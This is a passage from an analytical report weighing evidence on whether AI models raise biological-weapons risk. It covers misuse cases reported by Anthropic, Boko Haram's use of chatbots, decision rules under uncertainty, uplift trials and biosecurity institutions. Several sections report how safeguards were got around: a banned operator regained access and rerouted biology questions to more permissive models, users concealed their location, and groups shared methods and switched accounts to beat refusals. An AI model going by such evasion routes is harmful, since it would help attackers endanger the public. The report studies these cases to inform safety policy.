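| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Designing painkillers and other drugs from animal venoms, some of which could also yield paralysing agents | Help with a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones | Largely allowed it |
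| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Help with the research, and progress reports that left the agents' identities vague | Largely allowed it |

Anthropic explicitly estimates the uplift only in the bird flu case. It describes Claude's contribution as mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It calls the uplift limited and substantially lower than its stronger models would have given, but this is the company's own judgment, made without a comparison group. In the third case, an hour is fast for a grant application, but a proposal is far from a completed experiment.

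Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists, and it does not assert that they meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said of the mosquito-borne virus that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (quoted in Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The scientists themselves might not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

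Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than the evidence Anthropic published. Concealment is a reason for suspicion, but Anthropic doesn't offer its service in these users' countries, so honest scientists there would also have had to hide their location. The request to keep the toxins' identities vague is harder to explain innocently, though a secretive national programme might require it for defensive work too.

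Anthropic chose the five cases as some of the most notable it had found, so they are not a representative sample. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The users in the five cases were already trained, so the cases provide almost no evidence about novices with a grudge. They fit the view of the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, who, according to Digi24, told the Guardian that AI can amplify existing expertise without removing the need for it.

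These cases do provide some evidence about safeguards. The filters blocked the first project's original requests and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. But the operator of the platform behind the first project regained access within days of a ban and adapted the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. The virus research also continued. One company's filters can therefore reduce how much its own models contribute to a project without stopping it.

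Anthropic says the cases are "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of significant dual-use research by state actors who evade its controls. This reading is fair. The cases make it harder to claim that capable people have no interest in using AI for dangerous biology, but they don't show that anyone has built a weapon with AI's help.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

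The best evidence about an active terrorist group comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said that both main factions used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to identify captured equipment, work on explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

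The factions' use of the models was organized. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, and one session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up special units that put questions to the models and passed the answers to commanders. Trained members described the models' refusals as manageable. The study doesn't test whether their methods would work against the latest safeguards, so ICCT overstates the findings when it says the study shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass all of them.

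Former members also said their explosives had become more powerful, and one said that AI had taught the group to send 20 fighters where it might once have sent 200. Another told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If he is right, a model can replace some of the dangerous practice that sceptics regard as a barrier, at least with explosives.

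However, the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it made new kinds of attack possible. It relies on accounts from former members, who may misremember or exaggerate, and doesn't compare the group with similar units that had no AI. The members learned to use chatbots from foreign contacts, and such networks have long passed on weapons skills and tactics too, so improvements that members credit to a chatbot may partly come from those contacts.

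The findings are stronger evidence about adoption. Violent groups are using AI, and refusals don't reliably stop a group whose members share methods and switch accounts. The training sessions began in 2023, but the research appeared only in July 2026, so public knowledge can lag years behind events. A biological project that began at the same time could have stayed unknown for just as long.

Members still described conventional warfare, although some said they were open to mass-casualty weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that a group might hold back because indiscriminate killing could alienate the local communities it relies on for recruits and resources. Material barriers, organizational barriers, or a lack of time could also explain the restraint. The reason matters because better models might remove some of the practical barriers but would do little about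 a group's need for local support.

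## How to weigh a harm that has not happened

Neither the laboratory trials nor the record of attacks is enough to estimate the risk to within a factor of ten. Developers and governments must nevertheless decide how tightly to restrict models, and people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree on this because they use different decision rules. Some weight each outcome by its probability. Others give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or think public policy should not rely on probabilities this uncertain.

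### Expected value

To compare options by expected value, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results for each option. Suppose safeguards cut the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from 1.5% to 0.4%. This reduction of 1.1 percentage points saves 1,100 lives a year on average. If the true reduction is a hundred times smaller, it saves 11.

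Whether the safeguards are worth their cost depends on the value placed on a life. Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, cites rough American estimates of $10 million per life, which economists calculate from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. At that value, saving 1,100 lives a year is worth $11 billion, and saving 11 is worth $110 million. If the safeguards cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year in lost research and sales, they are worth it at 1,100 lives but not at 11. They break even at 100 lives a year, which corresponds to a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

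The 1.5% and 0.4% figures come from different scenarios in the survey by Williams and colleagues, so comparing them overstates the effect of the safeguards. In the second scenario, the risk without safeguards was 1.25%. That makes the reduction 0.85 points, or 850 lives a year, and some of it is due to the DNA screening that the scenario also assumed. But 100,000 deaths was the minimum size of the event. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, a reduction of 1.1 points would save 27,500 lives a year.

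The verdict therefore depends mostly on how much the safeguards reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Critics can fairly object that the multiplication makes a guess look like a calculation, though defenders can answer that it at least shows which guess matters. A doctoral researcher commenting on an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests first working out how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. Someone who is confident that the reduction is above 0.1 points doesn't need to know whether it is 0.5 or 1. But someone who finds anything from 0.011 to 1.1 plausible can't get a firm answer from expected value without deciding how much weight to give each figure.

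### When the worst cases dominate

The example used a single size of epidemic, but real epidemics vary widely in size. If epidemics that are ten times as deadly are 30 times as rare, each tenfold step up in deaths adds only a third as much to expected deaths as the step before. If they are only three times as rare, each step adds more than three times as much, and the total depends mainly on the largest epidemic that could happen.

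In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the worst cases may dominate in this way whenever people know little about how a system behaves at its extremes. Past observations mostly come from the middle of the range, so they give little evidence of how fast the probabilities fall beyond it. An analyst who admits this has to average over many possible distributions, including some in which extreme outcomes are fairly common. The average has a fatter tail than a single best-guess distribution, meaning that probability falls more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

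In his 2011 article, Weitzman illustrated the problem with two curves for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve and less than one in a million on the thin-tailed one, a 20,000-fold difference. Someone with data only from the middle of the range could hardly distinguish the two curves. For the same reason, counts of small biological attacks, many of them hoaxes, are weak evidence about the chance of an epidemic that kills millions.

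Weitzman proved that under certain assumptions the expected loss has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything to avoid the catastrophe. William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that a fat tail alone does not produce this result. Either the tail must be very fat or people must be extremely averse to risk, and in both cases the harm must become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit.

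Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that the infinite result disappears once there is a limit on how much an extra dollar can be worth to someone who has almost nothing. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. *Testing the dismal theorem* found that two of three widely used climate models did not support the dismal theorem, while the third did when the distant future carried substantial weight.

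Infinity is even less of a concern for epidemics, if the measure is deaths among people now alive, because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist. Weitzman called infinity a "side show" and worried mainly that the answer still depends heavily on where an analyst sets the limit. The criticism doesn't refute that part of his argument. In the extrapolation from past terrorist attacks, for example, raising the maximum from 10,000 deaths to a million increased the estimated average death toll per attack tenfold.

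Nordhaus's most useful criticism for the AI dispute is that the theorem contains no policies. A huge expected loss justifies a measure only to the extent that the measure reduces it. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on deflection. Similarly, if the deadliest engineered epidemics would come from states whose own experts could manage without a chatbot, filters on public models would not prevent them. People who cite the worst cases in support of safeguards need to show that the safeguards make those cases less likely.

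Weitzman compares the choice to buying fire insurance. One adviser tells a homeowner that insurance is unnecessary because few such houses burn down, and another, equally credible, says it is essential. The homeowner should lean towards buying it, because being wrong without insurance is much worse than being wrong with it. The comparison supports some precaution even among people who think the worried experts are no more credible than the sceptics. It doesn't show how much precaution to take, and a homeowner, unlike someone choosing precautions against AI risk, can read the premium and the cover in the policy before signing.

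This kind of reasoning can also be abused. If a large enough harm can outweigh any improbability, anyone can demand action by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking AI warnings seriously, replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. The same is true of most of the biological forecasts. A quarter of respondents in the later survey put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, but even a 0.005% chance of 100,000 deaths is an expected five deaths a year, which ordinary safety regulation could take into account. This reply is weaker if the forecasts are unreliable.

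### Precaution carries risks too

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify inaction on a serious threat. Few people on any side of this dispute would reject that. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Anthropic's practice of applying safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger is closer to the strong form, although the company does this only for models near a threshold.

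The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. For example, suppose natural epidemics kill 20,000 people a year on average, and models without filters on biology questions would cut that toll by 5% by speeding up work on vaccines. Filters that prevented this would lead to 1,000 more deaths a year, almost as many as the 1,100 they prevent in the earlier example. Both figures are speculative, and a principle that forbids any option that could lead to disaster would forbid both using the filters and not using them.

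Sunstein had conceded in an earlier article that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, and that precaution can work as a kind of insurance. His objection is to applying it to only one of the risks. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid the paralysis in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. On his version, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case if four conditions hold:

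1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Jeroen Hopster defends precaution as a rule for decisions in which cost-benefit analysis fails. He writes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to accept the fourth condition. An engineered epidemic probably meets it, since natural epidemics have killed millions and states have run biological weapons programmes. The first condition also seems to hold, because the forecasts differ so widely. The third holds for an epidemic, but the cautious option may also have an unacceptable worst case if it delays a vaccine in a natural pandemic.

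The second condition is the hardest to meet, and narrow safeguards meet it more easily than broad ones. Society loses little if a model refuses to guide someone through making a weapon, but it may lose a great deal if biologists can't use the best model for virology or drug design. Few people would say they care little about new medicines. Gardiner's conditions therefore give good support to narrow filters like those on Claude Opus 4, but much weaker support to broad ones like those on Claude Fable 5 at launch.

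*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the idea that precaution has a single defensible core. It disagrees with Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions in the standard environmental cases, and claims that a handful of separate precautionary practices, drawn from navigation, match them better. That criticism matters less here, because a company can use the four conditions as a checklist without believing they capture everything people mean by precaution.

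People who favour focusing on the worst case may do so for different reasons. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown probabilities from a willingness to give worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known, and argues that the second is the better foundation. If the reason for special caution is that the probabilities are unknown, better data would remove it. But a government that gives extra weight to disasters might keep a safeguard even if it knew that the safeguard caused 100 deaths a year and prevented only 90 on average, because the 90 represents a small chance of an enormous loss of life.

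### Doubt about the argument itself

Some people think the risk is so small that no special rule is necessary. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument for a very low probability holds only if the argument is sound. The probability of a catastrophe has to include the chance that it is not:

probability of catastrophe = (probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

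Suppose a risk is one in a million if the argument for that figure is sound and one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, and there is a 1% chance that it is flawed. The first case contributes about one in a million to the overall risk, and the second contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

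Mistakes are common enough for this to matter in practice. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are not bad enough to retract. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the analysis assumed.

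A flawed argument doesn't necessarily mean danger. In the same case, the two researchers corrected the mistake and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The risk if an argument is flawed is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, and someone who simply assumes it is high can make almost any activity look dangerous. Ord and colleagues address the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Their method affects a decision only if there is some reason to think one option is more dangerous than the other.

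In the AI dispute, this reasoning mostly affects people with very low estimates. Suppose someone puts the annual risk of a large epidemic at 0.005%, because novices lack skill and few people want to cause one. If there is a 5% chance that this argument is wrong, and the annual risk would then be 1%, the estimate should rise elevenfold, to about 0.055%. A sceptic can reduce this effect by offering several independent arguments. If three such arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and any one of them would be enough to keep the risk low, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. But arguments about planning, practical skill and organization are not fully independent, because one capable model might weaken all of them.

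Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about a model lowers very high risk estimates, just as it raises very low ones. Righetti's model multiplies six uncertain quantities to estimate an annual risk of 1.05% for a future with more capable AI. If the model has a 50% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk is 0.05% in that case, the combined estimate falls to 0.55%. If the chance of error is 95%, the estimate falls to 0.1%.

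However, a little doubt changes a low estimate proportionally much more than a high one. A 5% doubt multiplied the sceptic's figure by 11, while the same doubt would reduce Righetti's by only about 5%. Sceptics who want to lower the combined estimate therefore have to show that the argument for concern is probably wrong, not just that it might be. Many of their criticisms, such as the lack of data on how many people would attempt an attack, show only that it might be wrong.

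### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to how often similar events have happened, or by using a reliable model of how the event comes about. Asteroid forecasters can do both, since astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and physicists understand the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of human extinction caused by AI are guesses because they lack either kind of support. In one tournament, the median estimate for such an extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

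A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which one is better. Someone who puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1% could therefore have an excellent record and still overstate that risk by a factor of 10,000.

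They also argue on political grounds that governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that citizens cannot assess a number given without an explanation. This is a strong objection to justifying a broad ban with a survey median, but a weaker one to light rules such as disclosure.

Biological risk is easier to study than extinction, the subject of their essay. Researchers have data on natural epidemics and past attacks, and can run trials that measure part of AI's effect. But there are no past cases of a small group deliberately starting a large epidemic, and no data on how much a model's safeguards reduce the chance of one. The criticism therefore applies almost fully to the reduction of 1.1 percentage points, the number that mattered most in the expected-value example.

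The usual reply is that doing nothing also assumes a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch but had no large statistical trials to support them, and NASA had to decide anyway. The paper concludes that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough estimates. In the earlier example, a government weighing costs against lives saved is right to reject safeguards costing $1 billion a year only if they reduce the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, whether or not it has a figure in mind.

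The reply shows that nobody can avoid the question, but it doesn't show that the published forecasts are good answers to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor action, but they want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Better disease surveillance would meet this test because it also helps against natural epidemics, but blocking most biology questions would not, since that has little value if models add no risk.

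A policy that is worthwhile at low risk may be inadequate at high risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented beneath the essay that such confidence is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate the risk, and asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle for deciding which side should yield when the evidence is inconclusive, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

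### What can be undone

People who can't agree on the size of the risk may still agree to prefer reversible choices. Weitzman thought waiting to learn more would be a sensible part of climate policy if the damage were quickly reversible. He rejected it as the main policy because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 a century later.

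AI developers face a similar difference when they choose how to release a model. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can tighten the filters, ban users or withdraw the model. It can also loosen filters that prove too strict, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall those copies or add filters to them later.

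An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a new model would save 300 lives a year for ten years by speeding up medical research. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would also cause 2,000 deaths a year on average. A one-year test would show for certain whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Expected net lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 1,000 |
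| Wait a year, then publish if the test clears the model | 2,430 |
| Host the model for a year, then publish if the test clears it | 2,530 |

Publishing now saves 3,000 lives and causes an expected 2,000 deaths, so it looks worthwhile when considered alone. Waiting means not saving 300 lives in the first year, but it avoids all the harm, because the company never releases the model if it proves dangerous. Hosting does slightly better than waiting, because researchers can use the model during the test. This assumes that a hosted model is as useful and as dangerous as one with published weights. In practice, filters would probably reduce both the benefit and the danger, and some scientists can do more with a model they can run and modify themselves.

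The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the test. If the company learned nothing from the test and published the weights anyway, waiting a year would save 900 lives instead of 1,000. A company that delays a release to learn more should be able to say what it expects to learn. A test that is often wrong would be worth less than a perfect one, and the laboratory trials so far are far from perfect.

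A company that hosts its model can withdraw it after an attack but can't undo an epidemic, and if someone steals the weights, the effect may be much like publishing them. Delay can also do permanent harm. Weitzman noted that in climate policy both the build-up of greenhouse gases and a huge investment in unnecessary technology could be expensive, irreversible mistakes. If a filter delays a treatment, the deaths of patients in the meantime are just as permanent, so the option to loosen the filter later is valuable only if the company uses it promptly.

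The value of waiting also depends on what other developers do. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. If a rival published the weights of an equally capable model four months into the year-long test, the company's restraint would have delayed public access to those abilities by four months, and the test result would arrive eight months too late to prevent their release.

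## Which evidence would change minds

Waiting for a test makes sense only if people will act differently depending on the result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site trial's results before they were known, and questioned most of those people again afterwards. Their answers show how much one trial changed the minds of informed people.

### A result that surprised the experts

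The sample consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues give these median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The gaps between the two columns are 10 percentage points for the virologists, 8 for the superforecasters and 15 for the whole sample. All three exceed 6.9 points, the upper end of the trial's 95% confidence interval, so the typical forecaster expected more help from AI than the trial's results support.

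The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they thought nearly a third of novices would succeed without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate only 1.3-fold, while the superforecasters expected it to double. People who do this work every day may forget how hard it is for a beginner, which would fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that experts don't notice their most habitual skills. However, the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

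Most respondents then lowered their forecasts for future repeats of the trial. Their new median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. Their views of the overall danger changed much less. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

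The answers also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues think the evidence built consensus, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may have followed the group. Respondents also made their new forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that wrong advice from the models had contributed to many of the failures in cloning. Someone who had attributed those failures to poor manual skill might now expect better models to help more if the study were repeated.

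The institute also asked respondents how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found a large effect. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the perceived risk, which makes sense if the laboratory is one obstacle among several. But the lowest and highest quarters of the first estimates differed 200-fold, far more than respondents expected any trial to change their estimates, so much of their disagreement must be about something other than laboratory skill.

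Forecasters underestimated the models' knowledge in the institute's earlier survey, where most expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a written test. They later overestimated what novices could do with that knowledge. Both camps can find support in this record, and it is a good reason to test laboratory performance directly instead of predicting it from written scores.

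### Righetti's proposals

In his article for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, proposes running a large trial about every six months, in addition to the written tests that companies run before each release. Since models now outscore experts on most of these tests, he thinks trials are necessary to find out what a high score means in practice.

The proposal assumes that companies can reverse their decisions, as they can with hosted models. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says this reasoning fails when a release is irreversible or the stakes between trials are too high. People who believe one attack could kill millions may think the stakes are already too high, so the proposal will appeal most to those who consider the present risk small.

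According to Righetti, skilled staff are harder to find than money for such trials, especially people who can run the operation. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. He puts that at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but most benchmarks lose much of their value within months because models start to beat the experts. He suggests pooling contributions from AI companies or having government institutes run the trials.

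He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because such trials are harder to design and need closer supervision. If researchers wait until a model can clearly help experts, they will probably still be designing the study when its results are needed.

Righetti's last proposal is that companies build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. A reliable filter takes months to develop, so a company that waits for a bad result will have to delay its model or release it with a hurried filter. People who disagree about the present risk could agree to build safeguards now and decide later whether to rely on them. But Righetti also favours using safeguards early, so that developers can learn from customers and reduce false alarms. Models would then refuse some biologists' requests before any trial had shown a need for the safeguards.

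Righetti gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter, though not as a threshold. If 6.6% of novices still succeeded with the internet alone, a 15-point rise would bring the AI group to 21.6%. That rise is larger than the ten-point gain Righetti assumes for science and engineering graduates in his own risk model.

### How many people a trial needs

Whether a trial could detect such a rise depends mostly on its size. A standard approximation for comparing two success rates is:

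people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The number 7.85 comes from choosing an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size and a 5% chance of a false alarm (in either direction) if there is no effect. For a 15-percentage-point rise from 6.6%, the part in square brackets is about 0.231. Dividing it by 0.15² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 80 people per group. The approximation is rough when few people succeed, but good enough for comparing designs.

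| Success rate with AI | Change from 6.6% | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 15 points higher | 80 |
| 19.8% | Tripled | 100 |
| 13.2% | Doubled | 320 |
| 8.7% | 1.32 times as high | 2,500 |

The last row uses the Active Site team's estimate of the effect on the core tasks. Confirming an effect that small would take about 5,000 people, which is hardly practical. The team had groups of 76 and 77 people, so a repeat of the same size would probably detect Righetti's 15 points but would usually miss a doubling. A company that ran such a repeat and found nothing could fairly claim that AI had not transformed novices' abilities, but not that AI made no difference.

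Trials could detect uplift with fewer participants if they used tasks that more people can finish. If 20% succeeded without AI, a trial could detect a doubling to 40% with about 80 people per group instead of 320. Active Site similarly notes that its own results were more informative for individual steps, because more people completed them. Researchers could raise the success rate by allowing more time or setting easier tasks. Allowing more time would probably be better, because a real attacker could also take longer and easier tasks reveal less about difficult ones.

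Combining trials is another option. Four trials of the original size would together have about 306 people per group, almost enough to detect a doubling. But at two trials a year, they would test models up to 18 months apart, so the combined figure would not describe any of those models well.

Regular trials would also sometimes show uplift that isn't there. If AI doesn't help, a two-sided test at the 5% level still has a 2.5% chance of showing that it does. Over ten trials in five years, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 22%. Governments and companies should therefore repeat a surprising result before treating it as settled, although they could tighten hosted models' safeguards in the meantime.

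### Results that should move each position

All three positions make claims that future evidence could strengthen or weaken. The table lists the results that should count most.

| Position | Should raise concern | Should lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| The danger has already risen | Novices gain 15 points or more with current models, or trained scientists complete laboratory work they could not do before | A trial with current models excludes a doubling, and trained scientists gain little in the laboratory |
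| The warnings outrun the evidence | Two independent teams find a large gain, or investigators show that a model solved a problem that had stopped a real plot | Large trials keep finding no gain while scores on written tests rise |
| Precautions are due without proof | A trial finds a gain above a limit the developer set in advance | A trial excludes a gain of that size for the model in question |

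A trial of novices with current models is the most useful of these in the near term. Suppose someone thinks such models are equally likely to raise the success rate by 15 points or to add nothing. If a trial with 80 people per group finds a significant benefit, they should raise their probability of the 15-point gain from 50% to 97%. If it finds none, they should lower it to 17%. A few years without a catastrophe could not shift anyone's estimate nearly as much. The trial is more informative because it addresses a much narrower question, but that also means it can't show how many people would attempt an attack.

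People who think the danger has already risen often say that the 2025 trial tested outdated models. They would lose that argument if 2026 models also failed to help. Sceptics who attribute the 2025 result to tacit knowledge would likewise lose their argument if novices succeeded with better advice and no additional training. Either side could still find an excuse, such as that the trial was short or the tasks were harmless. Registering predictions beforehand, as Righetti advises, would make such excuses less convincing, particularly if people also said which result would change their policy.

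A trial with trained scientists would test the claim that AI helps experts first. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured what AI adds for them. If AI sped up their reports and grant applications but not their experiments, people who worry mainly about experts should worry less. The trial would be valuable even if AI added nothing, because published estimates of how capable such people already are disagree widely, and the group without AI would provide a measurement.

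Incident data would help most if someone collected them in the same way every year. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons before Anthropic's September 2026 report. The report's five cases were hand-picked, and its search covered only one month of activity, so it can't show a trend. If Anthropic repeated the search every six months and published how many accounts it covered, outsiders could see whether worrying work was becoming more common or just easier to find. An increase in untrained people getting past the planning stage should concern sceptics. If such attempts stayed rare as models improved, that would support the view that few people want to make biological weapons.

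Records from DNA suppliers could also show how often people place suspicious orders, and investigations might reveal whether the buyers had chatted with an AI model first. Hindustan Times reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed an open letter asking the US government to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for synthetic DNA, mainly to prevent misuse. The US had not passed such a law when the newspaper published its report in November 2026.

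Independent replication matters because the best evidence comes from one trial, run by Active Site. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares that trial with earlier studies, including two laboratory studies with only eight and ten participants. The trial was also partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up to work on safety. Its published design and numbers make it hard to argue that the funding influenced the result, but a replication by a second team with other funders would remove that doubt.

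An exact repeat of the trial may no longer be possible, because Anthropic has since deprecated Sonnet 4, one of the models used. In a repeat with newer models, the participants would also be more used to working with AI. Researchers could separate these two effects by giving a third group one of the 2025 models, if a developer restored access to it. Righetti says adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited the participants, though each additional group would need enough people.

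### Evidence that nobody can get, or not in time

Researchers can't run a randomized trial of model access on people who intend mass murder, the group whose results would matter most. They also can't test the final stages of an attack on real people, so evidence about those stages will continue to come from history, expert judgment and exercises on paper.

The problem is worse for novel weapons, since making one just to check a model's design would be dangerous and probably illegal. A developer can test whether its model helps scientists with a harmless problem of similar difficulty, but someone must judge whether the difficulty is similar. Thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2 will therefore depend partly on judgment, however many trials researchers run.

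Other evidence is possible but slow to produce. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that one participant at a June 2025 roundtable noted that research influencing policy that year had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. The Active Site trial was faster. The team published its results within about six months of the last session, though preparing and running the trial had taken more than a year. A repeat would take less preparation because the tasks are already designed and tested, but shortening the eight weeks in the laboratory would change what the trial measures.

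The record of attacks would take far longer to settle the question, since even decades without an epidemic would be weak evidence against a small annual risk. An epidemic caused with a model's help would change minds quickly, but a decision rule is meant to let governments act before that happens. Governments should therefore decide now how they would respond to the evidence they can realistically get. They should not require proof of a real attack, or proof that no model could ever help with one, because neither will arrive in time.

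Secrecy limits the evidence further. Participants in the roundtable suggested publishing general findings and passing sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. This is reasonable, because a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous task could also help an attacker. But most biologists would then have to accept restrictions based on evidence they couldn't read. Giving the details to reviewers who don't depend on AI companies for money would make the restrictions easier to accept.

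### Trials and institutions in preparation

Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial and could extend the method to people with more training, such as doctoral students, and to specialized biological software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says the company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The Federation of American Scientists includes among its policy options a government capability to measure uplift quickly, which would address the delay that participants complained about.

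In October 2026 the British government announced the largest new investment, plans for an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute computing and model credits, access to their models and technical support, according to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will be an independent non-profit. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that develops AI for biology, will collaborate on research.

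According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab's first tasks, however, are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. This work would be useful whichever side is right about AI, but it won't show how much AI helps attackers.

Biological attacks are hard to detect reliably. The Federation of American Scientists says that BioWatch, an American programme to detect such attacks in cities, lost trust because naturally occurring microbes kept setting off false alarms. A British system with the same problem would cause unnecessary emergencies and produce misleading incident data.

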